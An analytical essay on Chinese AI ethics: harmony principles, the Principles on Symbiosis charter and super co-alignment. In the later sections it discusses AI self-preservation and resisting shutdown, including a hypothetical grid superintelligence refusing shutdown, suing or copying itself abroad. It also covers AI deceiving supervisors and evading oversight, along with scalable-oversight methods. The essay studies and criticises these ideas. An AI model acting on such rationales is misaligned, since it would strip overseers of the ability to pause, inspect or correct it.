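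The English versions make the clause sound more definite than it is in Chinese. The version posted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences is headed "Harmony and Human-friendly", but the Chinese original has only 和谐友好, "harmony and friendliness", and does not specify who should be friendly to whom. Both English versions also use "human rights" for 权益, which means "rights and interests" and is broader and less demanding than 人权, the usual term for human rights.

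Nature has a smaller place in the national principles than in the Beijing text. The committee supported ecologically sustainable development in its preamble, and under its third principle AI should be environmentally friendly and save resources. But its last principle, which also concerns more advanced AI in the future, aims to keep AI beneficial to "society", where the Beijing text had "society and nature". A cleaner data centre would be enough to satisfy the national wording, while the Beijing wording at least suggests that nature's good matters as well as society's.

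Zeng seems to have noticed the difference. On the chart of schools of thought in his 2020 slides, he put the national committee and the Beijing principles under "AI for Sustainable Development" and listed "Harmonious AI" separately. The narrower text was not necessarily a defeat for him, since he also thinks that today's AI is only a tool, and a ministry's committee has good reason to write for the products people already use. But it did not give him official support for a future society with AI members. In *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, a chapter comparing China, Japan and South Korea, Gal (2019) found a similar split. Chinese policy leaned towards seeing AI as a tool, while Chinese scholarship and popular culture leaned towards seeing it as a partner.

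### The policy words behind harmony

Chinese officials reading these texts in 2019 would have recognised several political phrases. The most important was the "harmonious society", which President Hu Jintao promoted from 2004. In a 2005 speech he described it as democratic and law-governed, fair, honest and friendly, full of vitality, stable and orderly, and at peace with nature. China's economy was growing fast, but so were inequality, pollution and local protest, and the slogan was a promise to deal with these problems without weakening the Communist Party's rule. Di Toro notes that Xi Jinping uses the word harmony less often, but that it remains important in political language.

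"Ecological civilisation" means development that stays within environmental limits. Hu included the term in a major party report in 2007, and China added it to the state constitution in 2018. The phrase does not appear in the Governance Principles, but their references to green development and ecological sustainability belong to the same policy. An official can support the policy either because people need clean air and water or because other living things matter in themselves, but Zeng's ecology-centred view requires the second reason.

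The third phrase, a "community with a shared future", does appear in both 2019 texts. It is mainly a foreign-policy slogan, which Xi has used to call for cooperation among countries. The phrase refers to a community of human beings, and its Chinese name, 人类命运共同体, begins with the word for humankind. In English, "shared future" next to "human-machine harmony" might wrongly suggest a future shared with machines.

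### From harmony to control in 2021

The national committee's Ethical Norms of 2021 apply to people and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI. They are more detailed than the Governance Principles but are still recommendations. The committee included "human–computer harmony and friendliness" in the first of six basic requirements, advancing human welfare. Under the same requirement, AI should be "people-centered", and the aims of ecological sustainability and a community of common destiny are repeated.

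Di Toro finds the phrase about harmony and friendliness one of the most original in the Chinese documents and traces it to Confucian thought. She also sees Confucian influence in the instruction to practise "self-reflection and self-discipline" throughout an AI system's life. The vocabulary is Confucian, but the instruction applies to the people responsible for AI, not to AI itself. She contrasts the European Union's guidelines, which give human beings a "moral status of primacy", with a Chinese position paper of 2022 that has no such statement. In practice, the Norms differ little from the European guidelines on this point. The committee called humans "the ultimately responsible entities" and wanted AI always under human control. Under the Norms people may decline an AI service, leave an interaction with AI or stop a system at any time, and the power to stop a system is one that people would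 not normally have over a fellow member of society.

In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Zeng was one of the 24 experts in the drafting group. The experts' 2020 draft included "living in harmony and peace" as one of its values. The final version changed this to living in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies", which added justice and removed the word harmony. The underlying idea stayed much the same, that every human being belongs to a greater whole that thrives when its parts can thrive, and that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment.

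UNESCO went further on nature than the Chinese national texts. It made the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems one of its values, alongside human rights, diversity and interconnected societies. It was also more explicit about machines, stating that responsibility must always lie with people or with legal persons such as companies, and that AI systems should not have legal personality. Of these texts, UNESCO's comes closest to Zeng's idea of mutual dependence among living things, but it also rules out one way of making AI a member of society.

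### Harmony as political cover

The main political objection to harmony is that it is vague enough for a government to use against the people it is supposed to protect. This had happened before anyone applied the word to AI. During Hu's presidency, Chinese internet users began to say that censors had "harmonised" a post when they deleted it. When using the word this way became risky, people wrote "river crab" instead, which sounds almost the same in Chinese. A government that counts visible conflict as disharmony can call its critics the problem, and AI makes those critics much easier to find.

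The 2019 wording does little to prevent this. The harmony principle includes the security of society, and the committee did not explain how to weigh that security against a person's rights. Megvii's seat on the committee adds to the concern. In October 2019 the United States put the company on a trade blacklist, alleging that its technology had helped in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Megvii objected to the decision. The listing shows how little protection a general commitment to harmony and respect for rights offers without an independent check, though it does not show that the harmony principle was used to justify any surveillance.

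Harmony is also harder to test than principles such as privacy and fairness. In *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, Wu, Huang and Gong (2020) review techniques for putting principles into practice. Huang sat on the national committee. For privacy, the paper describes federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. For fairness, it discusses several measures, such as whether an algorithm gives different groups the same chance of a good result. These measures can conflict, but engineers can calculate them. The paper connects five common principles with techniques, and harmony is not one of them.

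Defenders of the word answer that censorship is a corruption of harmony. If harmony is the mutual adjustment that Li Chenyang describes, the principle requires anyone who builds or runs an AI system to find out whose interests conflict, listen to those people and look for an arrangement they can accept. Deleting a complaint would violate harmony because it hides the difference instead of reconciling it. The editor Song Bing adds that harmony should restrain our urge to dismiss values unlike our own.

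Zeng's record gives this answer some support. In the 2020 slides he criticised schools in China, America and the European Union that used cameras to read pupils' faces and emotions. He thought these systems had damaged relations between teachers and pupils, and he imagined a child who had spent 18 years under such cameras being asked to study AI as a profession. A classroom of watched children was not what he meant by harmony, even if it might look harmonious to a visitor. He also acknowledged that cameras might help to prevent bullying.

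I think the defenders are right about the philosophical meaning and the critics are right about the risk.

A duty to reconcile differences works only if people can disagree safely, but respect for harmony can keep them quiet. In a 2009 study, Konishi and colleagues found that the Japanese nurses they interviewed often disagreed with doctors or hospital rules but kept silent because of rank or seniority. The Governance Principles give people a right to know about AI's risks, but no procedure for objecting to a system and getting an answer.

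### What harmony would require of a delivery app

Zeng's example of the food-delivery riders provides a real system on which to test the clause. The slides name Meituan, which dominates the business in China together with Ele.me. Their software assigns orders, plans routes and sets the time allowed for each delivery. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* reported that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018.

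Zeng summarised the logic as "If others can speed up, so can you". Suppose a trip takes 32 minutes for a rider who obeys the traffic rules, and the app allows 35. A few riders go the wrong way down a street and arrive in 28 minutes. The software records the times but not the broken rules, so it cuts the limit to 30. The careful rider is now late and loses money. If he starts taking the same risk, his times become further evidence that the new limit is reasonable.

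This system conflicts with several parts of the 2019 harmony principle. AI should promote the common well-being of humanity, which includes riders and pedestrians, so the platform cannot consider only its customers and costs. A time limit that riders can meet only by breaking traffic law also conflicts with the requirements to follow human ethics and keep society safe. At a minimum, the platform would have to leave unsafe trips out of its calculations, allow extra time for bad weather and slow restaurants, and stop fining riders for delays they could not safely avoid.

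The phrase "human-machine harmony" is less helpful. A manager could claim harmony exists when riders follow the app smoothly and few complain. On Li's reading, the low number of complaints might be a warning, and the platform would need to ask riders what they think of the limits and change the schedule when their objections are sound. The clause does not specify which reading is correct, or whether the extra minutes should mean slower meals for customers, lower profits for the platform, or fewer orders for riders.

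In their first responses, Ele.me announced a button that let customers agree to wait five or ten minutes longer, and Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility. Ele.me's button made a rider's safety depend partly on the customer's patience, even though its appeal to goodwill between them sounds harmonious. Meituan's extra minutes were more useful because every rider could count on them, but they would not stop delivery time limits from tightening again.

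Zeng's 2018 idea of harmony leads to a different remedy, a machine that can understand danger and care about the person facing it. That is the long-term answer if the main fault is the software's lack of understanding, as he complained. But the platform does not have to wait for such a machine, because its managers already understand that a rider can die, and they choose what the software should optimise.

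Regulators took this more direct route. In July 2021 the market regulator and other central bodies told platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm", and to set more moderate targets and relax delivery times. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 went further because they are binding. Companies that use algorithms to schedule work must protect workers' pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that decide orders, working hours, rewards and penalties. A rider or an inspector can check a company's conduct against these requirements much more easily than against a call for harmony.

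## The Principles on Symbiosis: duties for humans and for living AI

*Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023) sets out 22 principles for humans and for AI that has become a form of life, and proposes rights for some future AI. It appeared online in the journal *AI and Ethics* in January 2023, fourteen months after UNESCO's member states agreed that AI systems should not have legal personality, and the journal later placed it in its 2025 volume. Zeng was one of the experts behind the UNESCO text. The principles are a scholars' proposal from Zeng's Center for Long-term AI. They do not contradict the UNESCO text outright, because they grant nothing to the systems people use today.

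Its roots are in environmental ethics. In April 2020 Zeng told the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that people are "only a portion of the ecosystem". *Principles on Artificial Intelligence for Biodiversity Conservation* (2022), of which he was lead author, called for AI development to move from a human-centred towards an ecology-centred approach. It treated AI as a means of protecting other living things, whereas the charter counts some AI among them.

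### Nine forms of life and a core of five

The drafters expect the future society to contain at least nine main forms of life:

- humans, non-human animals and plants, all products of natural evolution;
- humans with augmented intelligence, digital humans, AGI and superintelligence, which extend human beings or take human intelligence as their model;
- artificial animals and artificial plants.

Augmented humans would extend their minds with technology such as brain-computer interfaces. Digital humans would be software copies of people, made by simulating or uploading their minds. Zeng had already outlined this convergence in his 2020 slides, in which machines become more human, humans become more mechanical, and both end as "conscious living becomings".

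Five of the society's nine kinds of members form what the drafters call the "human-based" core: humans, augmented humans, digital humans, AGI and superintelligence. Only these five have duties. Animals and plants, natural or artificial, belong to the society and deserve protection, but they have no part in making the rules. The drafters admit that they chose this core from the viewpoint of modern humans.

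Present AI is not a member of the society. The drafters call it "machine intelligence", a lifeless computing system that looks intelligent and serves the living members. An artificial plant would therefore be a member because it is alive, but a program that proves new theorems would not. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues gave a second reason for excluding present AI: AI below the level of AGI could not work out shared values with people.

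These two reasons can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a laboratory builds a program that beats people at every mental task but has no inner life. It could negotiate over values, but it would not be alive. The charter has no category for such a program, because the drafters define AGI as both living and equal to humans in every cognitive ability. Zeng's usage has also shifted. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he described AGI, in its general sense, as an information-processing tool and reserved the phrase "life-like entity" for superintelligence. Under that usage, AGI would no longer qualify for membership.

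There may also be no single line between lifeless and living AI. Yang Qingfeng, the Fudan philosopher, argued in a 2025 article that the path from narrow AI to superintelligence has several partial breaks. At one, AI turns from a tool into an agent, and at another it becomes a subject of knowledge. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that there is no agreed technical threshold for superintelligence either. This uncertainty matters because a company that wanted to keep selling and deleting copies of an AI would have reasons to deny that the AI was alive. The charter makes humans responsible for checking the beings they create, but provides no test and no independent examiner.

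### The 22 principles

| Who must follow it | Principle | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| AGI and superintelligence | Nature-inspired humanisation | Builders learn from natural intelligence and make AI humanlike enough to fit into human society |
| | Artificial consciousness | Builders give AI consciousness by degrees |
| | Artificial emotion | AI has the emotional capacity it needs to communicate with people |
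| | Empathy and altruism | AI equals or surpasses humans in both |
| | Safety | AI avoids hazards, does not harm people and does not stand by while they come to harm |
| | Respect for privacy | AI uses and shares private information only with informed consent |
| | Avoiding bias and misunderstanding | AI corrects its mistaken ideas about humans through contact with them |
| | Enabling human transformation | AI helps people become augmented or digital humans when they explicitly need this |
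| | Common morality and ethics | AI follows human morality as far as it can and treats other life on similar principles |
| | Constraint mechanisms | AI complies with laws and other limits |
| | Existence protection | AI protects its own existence, within limits |
| Humans | Respect for life | Humans protect natural and artificial life |
| | Empathy | Humans do not do to other life what they would not want it to do to them |
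| | Privacy for AI | Humans respect AI's privacy while it poses no actual challenge to their safety |
| | Avoiding bias and discrimination | Humans do not discriminate against other higher intelligences, nor enhanced humans against ordinary ones |
| | Creators' responsibility | Humans check and verify the beings they help to build |
| | Legal adaptation | Humans write laws suited to a society with several kinds of member |
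| Both | Respect for values, rights and autonomy | Each side respects the other's choices and interests |
| | Respect for diversity of intelligence | Nobody fools or disadvantages others because of their level or kind of intelligence |
| | Collaboration and coordination | All sides reconcile conflicting interests and help to make the rules |
| | Mutual trust | All sides communicate openly, and the more intelligent do more of the work |
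| | Promoting sustainable symbiosis | All sides protect nature and look for arrangements that benefit everyone |

Several of the eleven principles for AI are in effect instructions to its builders, since a machine can't, for example, have a duty to become conscious before it is conscious. The charter is therefore partly a code of conduct for a future society and partly a specification for the AI that people would have to build for it.

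The Chinese proposals most similar to it share this two-sided structure. In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Xia proposes replacing value alignment with "value symbiosis", which rests on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. Zeng, Lu and Sun spell out in much more detail what each side would owe the other.

### The principles that shape design

Artificial consciousness is the most consequential of the design principles. The drafters hold that a conscious being can make safer decisions because it truly understands its information. This extends Zeng's complaint that delivery software did not know what speeding up meant for a rider. Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, offer some support for the idea that AI could be conscious. They rely on functionalism, the theory that a mental state depends on what it does and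 not on what it is made of. But a conscious AI would not necessarily be safe. A burglar understands what he is doing and still does harm. Consciousness might prevent mistakes that come from ignorance, but it would not remove bad intentions.

An AI might meet the emotion principle with a convincing display alone, because the Principles on Symbiosis describe emotion as a tool for expression and communication. Empathy and altruism require more, because a system that only displayed concern could drop it when unobserved. In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng arranges the abilities behind moral AI in a sequence that starts with self-perception and telling oneself from others, and leads through empathy to altruism and moral decisions. He hopes that future AGI will resemble the Confucian *junzi*, the Daoist *zhenren* ("a man of pure soul") or a Buddha.

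The Principles on Symbiosis rely on law as well as good character. AGI and superintelligence would have to comply with the law, and compatibility with human laws is a condition of membership. An AI that met this condition could expect privacy, respect for its autonomy and some protection of its life. The Japanese guidelines of 2017 set a similar condition but offered AI nothing in return.

Under the clause on existence protection, AGI and superintelligence are to protect their own existence as long as this does not endanger the existence of humans or other intelligent beings. An AI loses this protection if it breaks the law and is condemned by a legal decision.

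The charter's safety principle is very close to Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm. Its existence protection principle is much like his Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself. The charter has no equivalent of his Second Law, which requires a robot to obey human orders and takes priority over self-protection. Under the charter, a superintelligence must obey the law but need not obey its owner or maker.

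There is a good argument for leaving obedience out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, fears superintelligences "obedient to the commands and values of a tiny handful of people", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. An AI that answers to the law would be less useful to a would-be dictator. But leaving obedience out also means that no person has a clear right to order the AI to stop.

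### Why humans should change first

The drafters justify the human duties partly by self-interest. Spelled out, their argument is this:

1. People will very likely create intelligent life that equals or surpasses them, and will then lose the top place in intelligence.
2. Humans hold that place now, and they strongly affect whether other forms of life survive.
3. If humans cannot live in harmony with the life that already exists, the new life is more likely to be unable to live in harmony with humans.
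4. Humans want to live safely alongside the new life.
5. So humans should put their relations with other life in order before stronger minds arrive.

The fourth premise is implicit, and hardly anyone would deny it. The argument depends mainly on the third. Zeng, Lu and Sun state it as a claim about probability, so something must connect how people treat pigs or forests with how a superintelligence treats people.

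The most plausible connection is that AI systems learn from what humans write. Zeng and colleagues later argued that human data and "the patterns of coexistence between humanity and nature" will shape how a superintelligence sees us. A small example is the chatbot that answered Zeng's question about ants with a list of uses for them. If so, the order of events also matters, because a model can only learn from a record that people have already made.

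But the effect could be small. The human record also contains animal protection laws and much writing against cruelty, and developers can choose what to train on, which is much quicker than reforming agriculture. Zeng and colleagues also hope that a superintelligence will learn morality from human societies while discarding human selfishness. If it can, a poor human example need not make it behave badly. Otherwise, it could still copy our wars and frauds even if we treated animals better. An experimenter could test part of the claim by training similar models on texts with different attitudes to animals and comparing how they treat weaker parties, but the charter cites no such experiment.

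Reciprocity is a less promising link. People return favours to those who can help or hurt them later, and humans might be unable to help or hurt a superintelligence. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees, a far weaker party that humans have a reason to keep alive because bees pollinate crops. Bees get this protection because they are useful, not because they were kind to other insects, and humans might not be useful to a superintelligence.

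Zeng's comparison with ants, reported by Yenching Academy, does not supply the missing cause either. Some ants herd aphids for their sugary liquid, and others raid neighbouring nests and carry off the young to work for them. But people don't decide whether to poison a nest by considering how its ants have treated other insects. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer takes the comparison further by supposing that ants had been able to align humans with their interests. He writes imagined memoirs of humans aligned in different ways, and concludes that no version seems completely satisfactory, even from the ants' point of view. Defenders of the charter can correctly answer that ants did not create humans or write the books we learn from, but this moves the argument from the analogy back to learning.

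The argument is stronger as a moral one. The charter's empathy principle for humans closely follows Confucius's rule not to impose on others what you do not want yourself. Like the ant comparison, it is an appeal to consistency. This gives people a reason to treat animals better even if superintelligence never comes, but it is no basis for predicting what a superintelligence would do.

The moral version, taken seriously, requires more than the Principles on Symbiosis do. Under the principle of respect for life, humans may practise "humane and sustainable exploitation" of animals and plants, while AI should treat other life on principles similar to human ones. A superintelligence that adopted the human standard could keep people as a good farmer keeps sheep. The empathy principle would forbid that, because people do not want to be kept that way, but it would also forbid much of the farming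 that respect for life allows. The Principles do not resolve this conflict.

### Intelligence without benevolence

The charter also argues, more optimistically, that because superintelligence surpasses humans in every cognitive ability, including social intelligence, its empathy and altruism will "likely far surpass" ours.

This argument confuses understanding people with caring about them. A skilled fraudster reads his victims' feelings better than most of their friends do. According to Bostrom's more general orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Zeng and colleagues concede much of this in their 2025 paper, where they warn that AI could use its understanding of other minds to deceive people and escape oversight. Altruism is also a disposition, not a cognitive ability, so it does not follow from the definition of superintelligence.

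The philosopher Young E. Rhee challenges the orthogonality thesis. According to Fudan University, Rhee argues that intelligence develops through a body and its surroundings, and that goals come from a being's lived experience instead of abstract programming. On this view, a superintelligence that coldly eliminates people for efficiency is a myth. Rhee may be right about where goals come from, but lived experience can also produce dangerous goals, as it does in tigers. Anyone who argues from this view that AI will be benevolent must also explain which experiences would make a machine kind and who would ensure that it had them.

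A better reply is that the charter has a principle telling builders to develop empathy, which would be unnecessary if empathy came automatically with intelligence. Hejuan Zhao (2025) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton similarly wants builders to give AI something like a maternal instinct, so that it would not choose to stop caring about humans even if it could rewrite its own code. Hinton says most mothers would not switch off their instinct even if doing so made life easier.

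In Hinton's analogy, AI would care for humans as a mother loves her child, however the child behaves. Humans would then not need to reform before AI arrives. This would be a safer foundation, but nobody knows how to build it. By contrast, *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, by the Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa, assumes that superintelligence will probably put its own survival first without considering human values.

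Zeng has become less confident. In the 2026 China Daily interview, he said people hope superintelligence will be "superaltruistic" but must ask what happens if it turns out "super-malevolent". He concluded that developers should slow down and put safety first.

### Creating someone who can be harmed

If builders made AI conscious and emotional, they would have to consider whether it might suffer, which today's developers can mostly set aside. Because software can be copied, one badly designed mind could quickly become thousands of unhappy ones. Safety testing would also be troubling, because engineers test systems by frightening, deceiving or threatening them in simulations and discard the versions that fail.

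The charter gives these early versions little protection. Its drafters want consciousness to arrive gradually, which implies many prototypes that feel something but are less intelligent than humans. The charter reserves the rights to privacy and autonomy for AGI and superintelligence. A prototype would be owed only the general respect due to life, and only if people recognised it as alive.

Zeng could answer that the risk is worth taking because an AI that understands nothing will never be safe, but this assumes that consciousness improves safety, which is doubtful. A more cautious defence starts from Wang and Ma's functionalism. If consciousness depends on how a system works, engineers might produce it by accident while trying to make AI more capable, and a society with rules ready would be less likely to abuse a conscious AI. This is a good reason to have a charter, but it doesn't support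 the charter's recommendation to make AI conscious on purpose.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, an answer on their book's website, they say that holding back from superintelligence is best for both humans and possible machine minds. A pause would spare the prototypes, and Zeng's call to slow down is a step toward one. But he still treats living AI as a goal to reach carefully, while their argument implies that nobody should attempt it for the foreseeable future.

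### A shutdown case

Suppose a superintelligence has run a country's electricity grid for five years and has broken no law. The operator wants to shut the AI down permanently. Whether the charter allows this depends on the operator's reason.

Suppose the operator wants to shut down an AI because it has found a cheaper system. The principle of respect for life says humans should not challenge the survival of AGI and superintelligence for their own overall benefit, but it protects "life groups" rather than individuals. If fifty superintelligences exist, ending one would not destroy the group, just as shooting one wolf does not destroy the species. The empathy principle gives the individual AI some protection, since no human wants to die to make room for a cheaper replacement. Together, the two principles weigh against the shutdown, but they clearly rule it out only if the AI is the last of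 its kind.

Suppose engineers find a one per cent chance that the system will cause a blackout within a year and kill 10,000 people, an expected loss of 100 lives. Humans may override respect for life only in the face of an "extreme existential risk to human existence", and no blackout threatens the species. The AI's own duties might still require it to accept a shutdown, because it may protect itself only while it does not endanger "the existence of humans". They would require this if the phrase covers individual lives, but not if it means humanity as a whole.

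The safety principle also forbids the AI to let people come to harm through inaction. If it calculates that 200 patients would die because hospitals lost power during the changeover, it has a reason to refuse. It is probably the only party able to do this calculation, and its own life depends on the result.

In the gravest version, researchers put the chance that superintelligences will wipe out humanity at ten per cent. The exception covers this case and lets humans act even against the whole group. Yet the Principles on Symbiosis set no level of probability and name no body to judge it. They also require that the existence of "both groups" pose the risk, apparently meaning AGI and superintelligence. Read literally, this would prevent humans from using the exception against a dangerous superintelligence if AGI were harmless, which can hardly be the intended meaning.

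The AI could resist being switched off by arguing its case and, if the law let it sue, by going to court, but it could not kill the engineers. Copying itself to a data centre abroad would be wrong if the law forbade it, so how far the AI could go depends on a law that does not exist yet. If that law gave owners an unlimited right to switch off their machines, an AI with a clean record would break the law by refusing, and a court could then condemn it. If the law required a hearing first, the operator would have to wait. The charter gives AI a share in writing these laws, so a superintelligence would help decide when people may end it.

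Much of the conflict would ease if the charter distinguished pausing from deleting. An AI stored intact and ready to restart is somewhat like a patient under anaesthetic, though one left in storage forever is closer to dead. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes a rival model that includes reversibility among its conditions. AI may learn and improve within set limits, while humans keep authority over goals and high-impact exceptions. Under those rules, the operator could pause the grid system immediately and debate its future later.

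### Rights and human control

The shutdown case shows why critics fear that rights for AI would weaken human control. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, uses "symbiosis" to mean almost the opposite of protecting an AI's existence. Tang says a symbiotic system steps back when the community no longer needs it, and calls one that resists shutdown by copying itself or inventing new demands "parasitic". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, raised a broader political concern in 2026, writing that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

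The clearest weak point is the duty to respect an AI's privacy as long as the AI poses no actual challenge to human safety. Engineers find out whether it poses one by inspecting its records and inner workings, which its privacy would cover. The charter also obliges AI to explain itself, but an explanation from a system that intends to deceive is of little use. CBS News says that AI agents already act in ways that appear designed to evade detection, and cites the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Courts usually override a person's privacy when they find grounds for suspicion, but with a superintelligence those grounds might appear too late.

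The best reply is that rights can make control easier by giving AI a reason to cooperate. An AI that expects a fair hearing, rather than deletion whenever it becomes inconvenient, has less reason to hide its plans. Zeng and colleagues add that AGI and superintelligence will ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist whatever people prefer, so it is wise to think about the terms beforehand.

This works only if the AI wants to survive and trusts the humans' promise. The charter partly creates the problem, since it tells builders to make AI protect itself. Leaving that instruction out would help, though perhaps not enough, because a system with almost any goal has some reason to stay switched on until it achieves that goal.

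Zeng insists in his slides on "No Giving Up of Meaningful and Sufficient Human Control", and the 2025 paper on super co-alignment leaves the final decision to humans. Neither commitment appears among the 22 principles. The drafters could add a principle that lets humans pause any AI immediately but requires a hearing before anyone deletes it. That would keep most of the protection they want for living AI and meet much of Tang's concern. It would also make AI less than an equal member of society, because people have no such power over one another.

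## Super co-alignment: changing human values as well as AI's

The 2023 charter set out what humans and living AI would owe each other, but its drafters did not explain how people could get a superintelligence to meet its obligations. Zeng and fifteen co-authors took up this problem in their paper on super co-alignment, which they first posted on 24 April 2025 and had revised four times by 28 June. One version has a different title, *Redefining Superalignment* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

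The paper proposes a design and reports no experiment of its own, although it cites early tests of empathic agents by members of the same group. In this proposal, people would oversee AI from outside, AI would develop something like a conscience, and the two would eventually design shared values together. Zeng and colleagues admit that even then there would be "no guarantee" that superintelligence would live in harmony with humans.

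### The case against one-way alignment

In most alignment research, people supply the values and the machine learns them, as in training on human feedback. Scalable oversight uses AI to help human judges when the work becomes too hard for them. For example, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which is right. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, as people would have to supervise a superintelligence. In the best-known experiment, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on the judgements of a much weaker GPT-2-level model and recovered much of GPT-4's ability.

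Zeng and colleagues give these methods some credit but expect them to fail with a superintelligence. A strong model could learn to deceive its supervisor without being detected. Mistakes in the goal would also do more damage, because a more capable system is better at exploiting a badly specified reward. And human values differ between cultures and change over time, so a fixed target would go out of date. In the abstract of the June 2025 version, Zeng and colleagues add that imposing human values in one direction "cannot accommodate superintelligence's autonomy".

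Most of these objections do not support co-alignment. A superintelligence that can deceive a weaker supervisor can also deceive a weaker negotiating partner. If human values change, people can update what the AI learns without asking for its opinion. Only the point about autonomy is a reason to give AI a say in the values themselves, and it assumes that people ought to build a system with that much autonomy and then respect it.

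Zeng and colleagues also see "no reasonable logic" by which a superintelligence would keep conventional human values, since they expect it to be able and willing to improve on them. It is fair to assume that it would be able to, but it does not follow that it would be willing. A system that cared about its present values would use its intelligence to protect them, just as the mothers in Hinton's comparison would keep their instinct.

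### Oversight from outside

Behavioural tests alone cannot show whether a model has adopted a value or merely learned to pass. Zeng and colleagues therefore want an automated system that scores a model on several dimensions, searches inside the model for the cause of any bad result, and corrects it. People would use the findings to improve their supervision and would still make the final decision.

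Suppose a hospital's model keeps sending elderly patients home too early. Ordinary retraining would reward it for keeping them longer, but might not change the reason it sends them home early. Engineers who examined the model's inner workings might find that it ranks patients by how many years they have left to live. They could then correct the ranking, and doctors would decide whether age should count at all.

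The safeguards would have several layers and change as AI becomes more capable and human ethics develops. Zeng and colleagues cite research on "progress alignment", in which an AI tracks and predicts moral change. For that research, Zeng's co-author Yang Yaodong and others trained models on texts from nine centuries to study how moral views had shifted.

This plan relies heavily on AI to check AI. The automated system would correct biases in human supervision as well as faults in the model, which helps when a tired reviewer marks a good answer wrong. But it could also dismiss a sound human objection as a bias. Zeng and colleagues also want people to set "inviolable red lines" while the AI rebuilds its own safety boundaries by reasoning about them. These demands are compatible only if there are some limits the AI cannot change, and Zeng and colleagues do not specify which. They concede that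 the inner workings of a superintelligence would be complex and hidden, so people might have to take the automated explanation on trust.

### Alignment from within

Supervisors can teach only what they think to include. Zeng and colleagues hope that an AI with a conscience would also behave well in situations nobody foresaw. Intrinsic alignment, their name for this, would develop in steps:

1. The AI acquires a sense of self. It perceives its own body, accumulates experience, learns what it can do and recognises how its actions affect others.
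2. It distinguishes itself from others and infers what they believe, want and intend. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind.
3. It responds to other people's feelings as if they were its own, which is affective empathy.
4. It forms moral intuitions, learns to reason about right and wrong, and eventually helps others without instructions.

Zeng and colleagues model this sequence on the evolution of morality in mammals. In an account they take from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, care began with offspring and spread to mates, kin and the wider group, sustained by fear of separation and pleasure in affection. They want builders to start now, while AI is still controllable, much as parents teach a child before it is strong enough to do serious harm.

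Mammals are a mixed precedent for AI that cares about others, because they nurse their young but also fight rival groups. People tend to feel more empathy for those like themselves, so an AI that learned to care in this way might care most about other AIs.

An AI's own experience could also mislead it. Zeng and colleagues want machines to follow the golden rule and treat others as they would wish to be treated. If engineers can pause an AI for a month and restart it without loss, it might see little harm in putting a person into a month-long coma. Theory of mind should correct this mistake, because it includes recognising that others have different needs. But the AI would then rely on accurate knowledge of people for much of what empathy is meant to provide in the design, and an AI that wants to deceive people needs the same knowledge.

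Zeng and colleagues do not expect an AI's conscience to be enough. When helping one person means failing another, its sense of justice may differ from what people would choose, so people must set the priorities. They also think intrinsic alignment would make human control more meaningful, because an AI that understood why people want to be safe would understand the purpose of a safety rule.

### Wang Yangming's four sentences

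The group's philosophical source for intrinsic alignment is Wang Yangming, the Confucian who thought a humane person would regret even smashed tiles. Wang summed up his thought in four sentences. In Zeng's English version, the mind in itself is neither good nor evil; good and evil appear when intentions form; conscience knows good from evil; and moral knowing means doing good and eliminating evil.

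Applied to AI, the teaching suggests that a system without goals is morally neutral, but that once it pursues goals, it needs an inner ability to tell good ones from bad and act on the difference. Wang also taught the unity of knowledge and action, by which a man who says he should care for his parents but neglects them does not really know that he should. This resembles the group's complaint that present AI can obey a rule without understanding it.

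However, Wang believed that people are born with moral knowledge, which selfish desires cloud and self-cultivation uncovers. A machine has no inborn moral knowledge, so engineers would have to build it in. Wang's doctrine of the unity of knowledge and action does not help them test the result, either. If a model describes a harm correctly and then causes it, Wang would conclude that it never truly knew the act was harmful, but the engineers need to find that out before the model acts.

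Two of Wang's students disagreed about how much effort the teaching demands. Wang Ji argued that if the mind has no good or evil, intentions have none either, so a person who grasps this needs no moral practice. Qian Dehong insisted on constant practice in doing good and removing evil. Their teacher replied that Wang Ji's way suited a few people of exceptional insight and that everyone else needed Qian's. Builders of AI have good reason to side with Qian, and Zeng and colleagues in effect do so by keeping outside oversight of AI.

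### Who has the last word

The central tension in super co-alignment is over authority. Zeng and colleagues base outside oversight on "human-centered ultimate decision", but they also want humans and superintelligence to shape their values together. Their discussion of joint design does not mention a human veto. They call the superintelligence they want "fundamentally human-centric" in the same passage where they expect it to move beyond conventional human values.

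One way to reconcile these commitments is to apply them at different times. People would decide everything until AI reached AGI, and joint design would begin after that, because the group thinks lesser systems could not take part. This is consistent, but human control would end just when AI became most dangerous. Alternatively, people could keep a permanent veto over changes to the shared values. That would be safer, but it would make the superintelligence an adviser instead of an equal.

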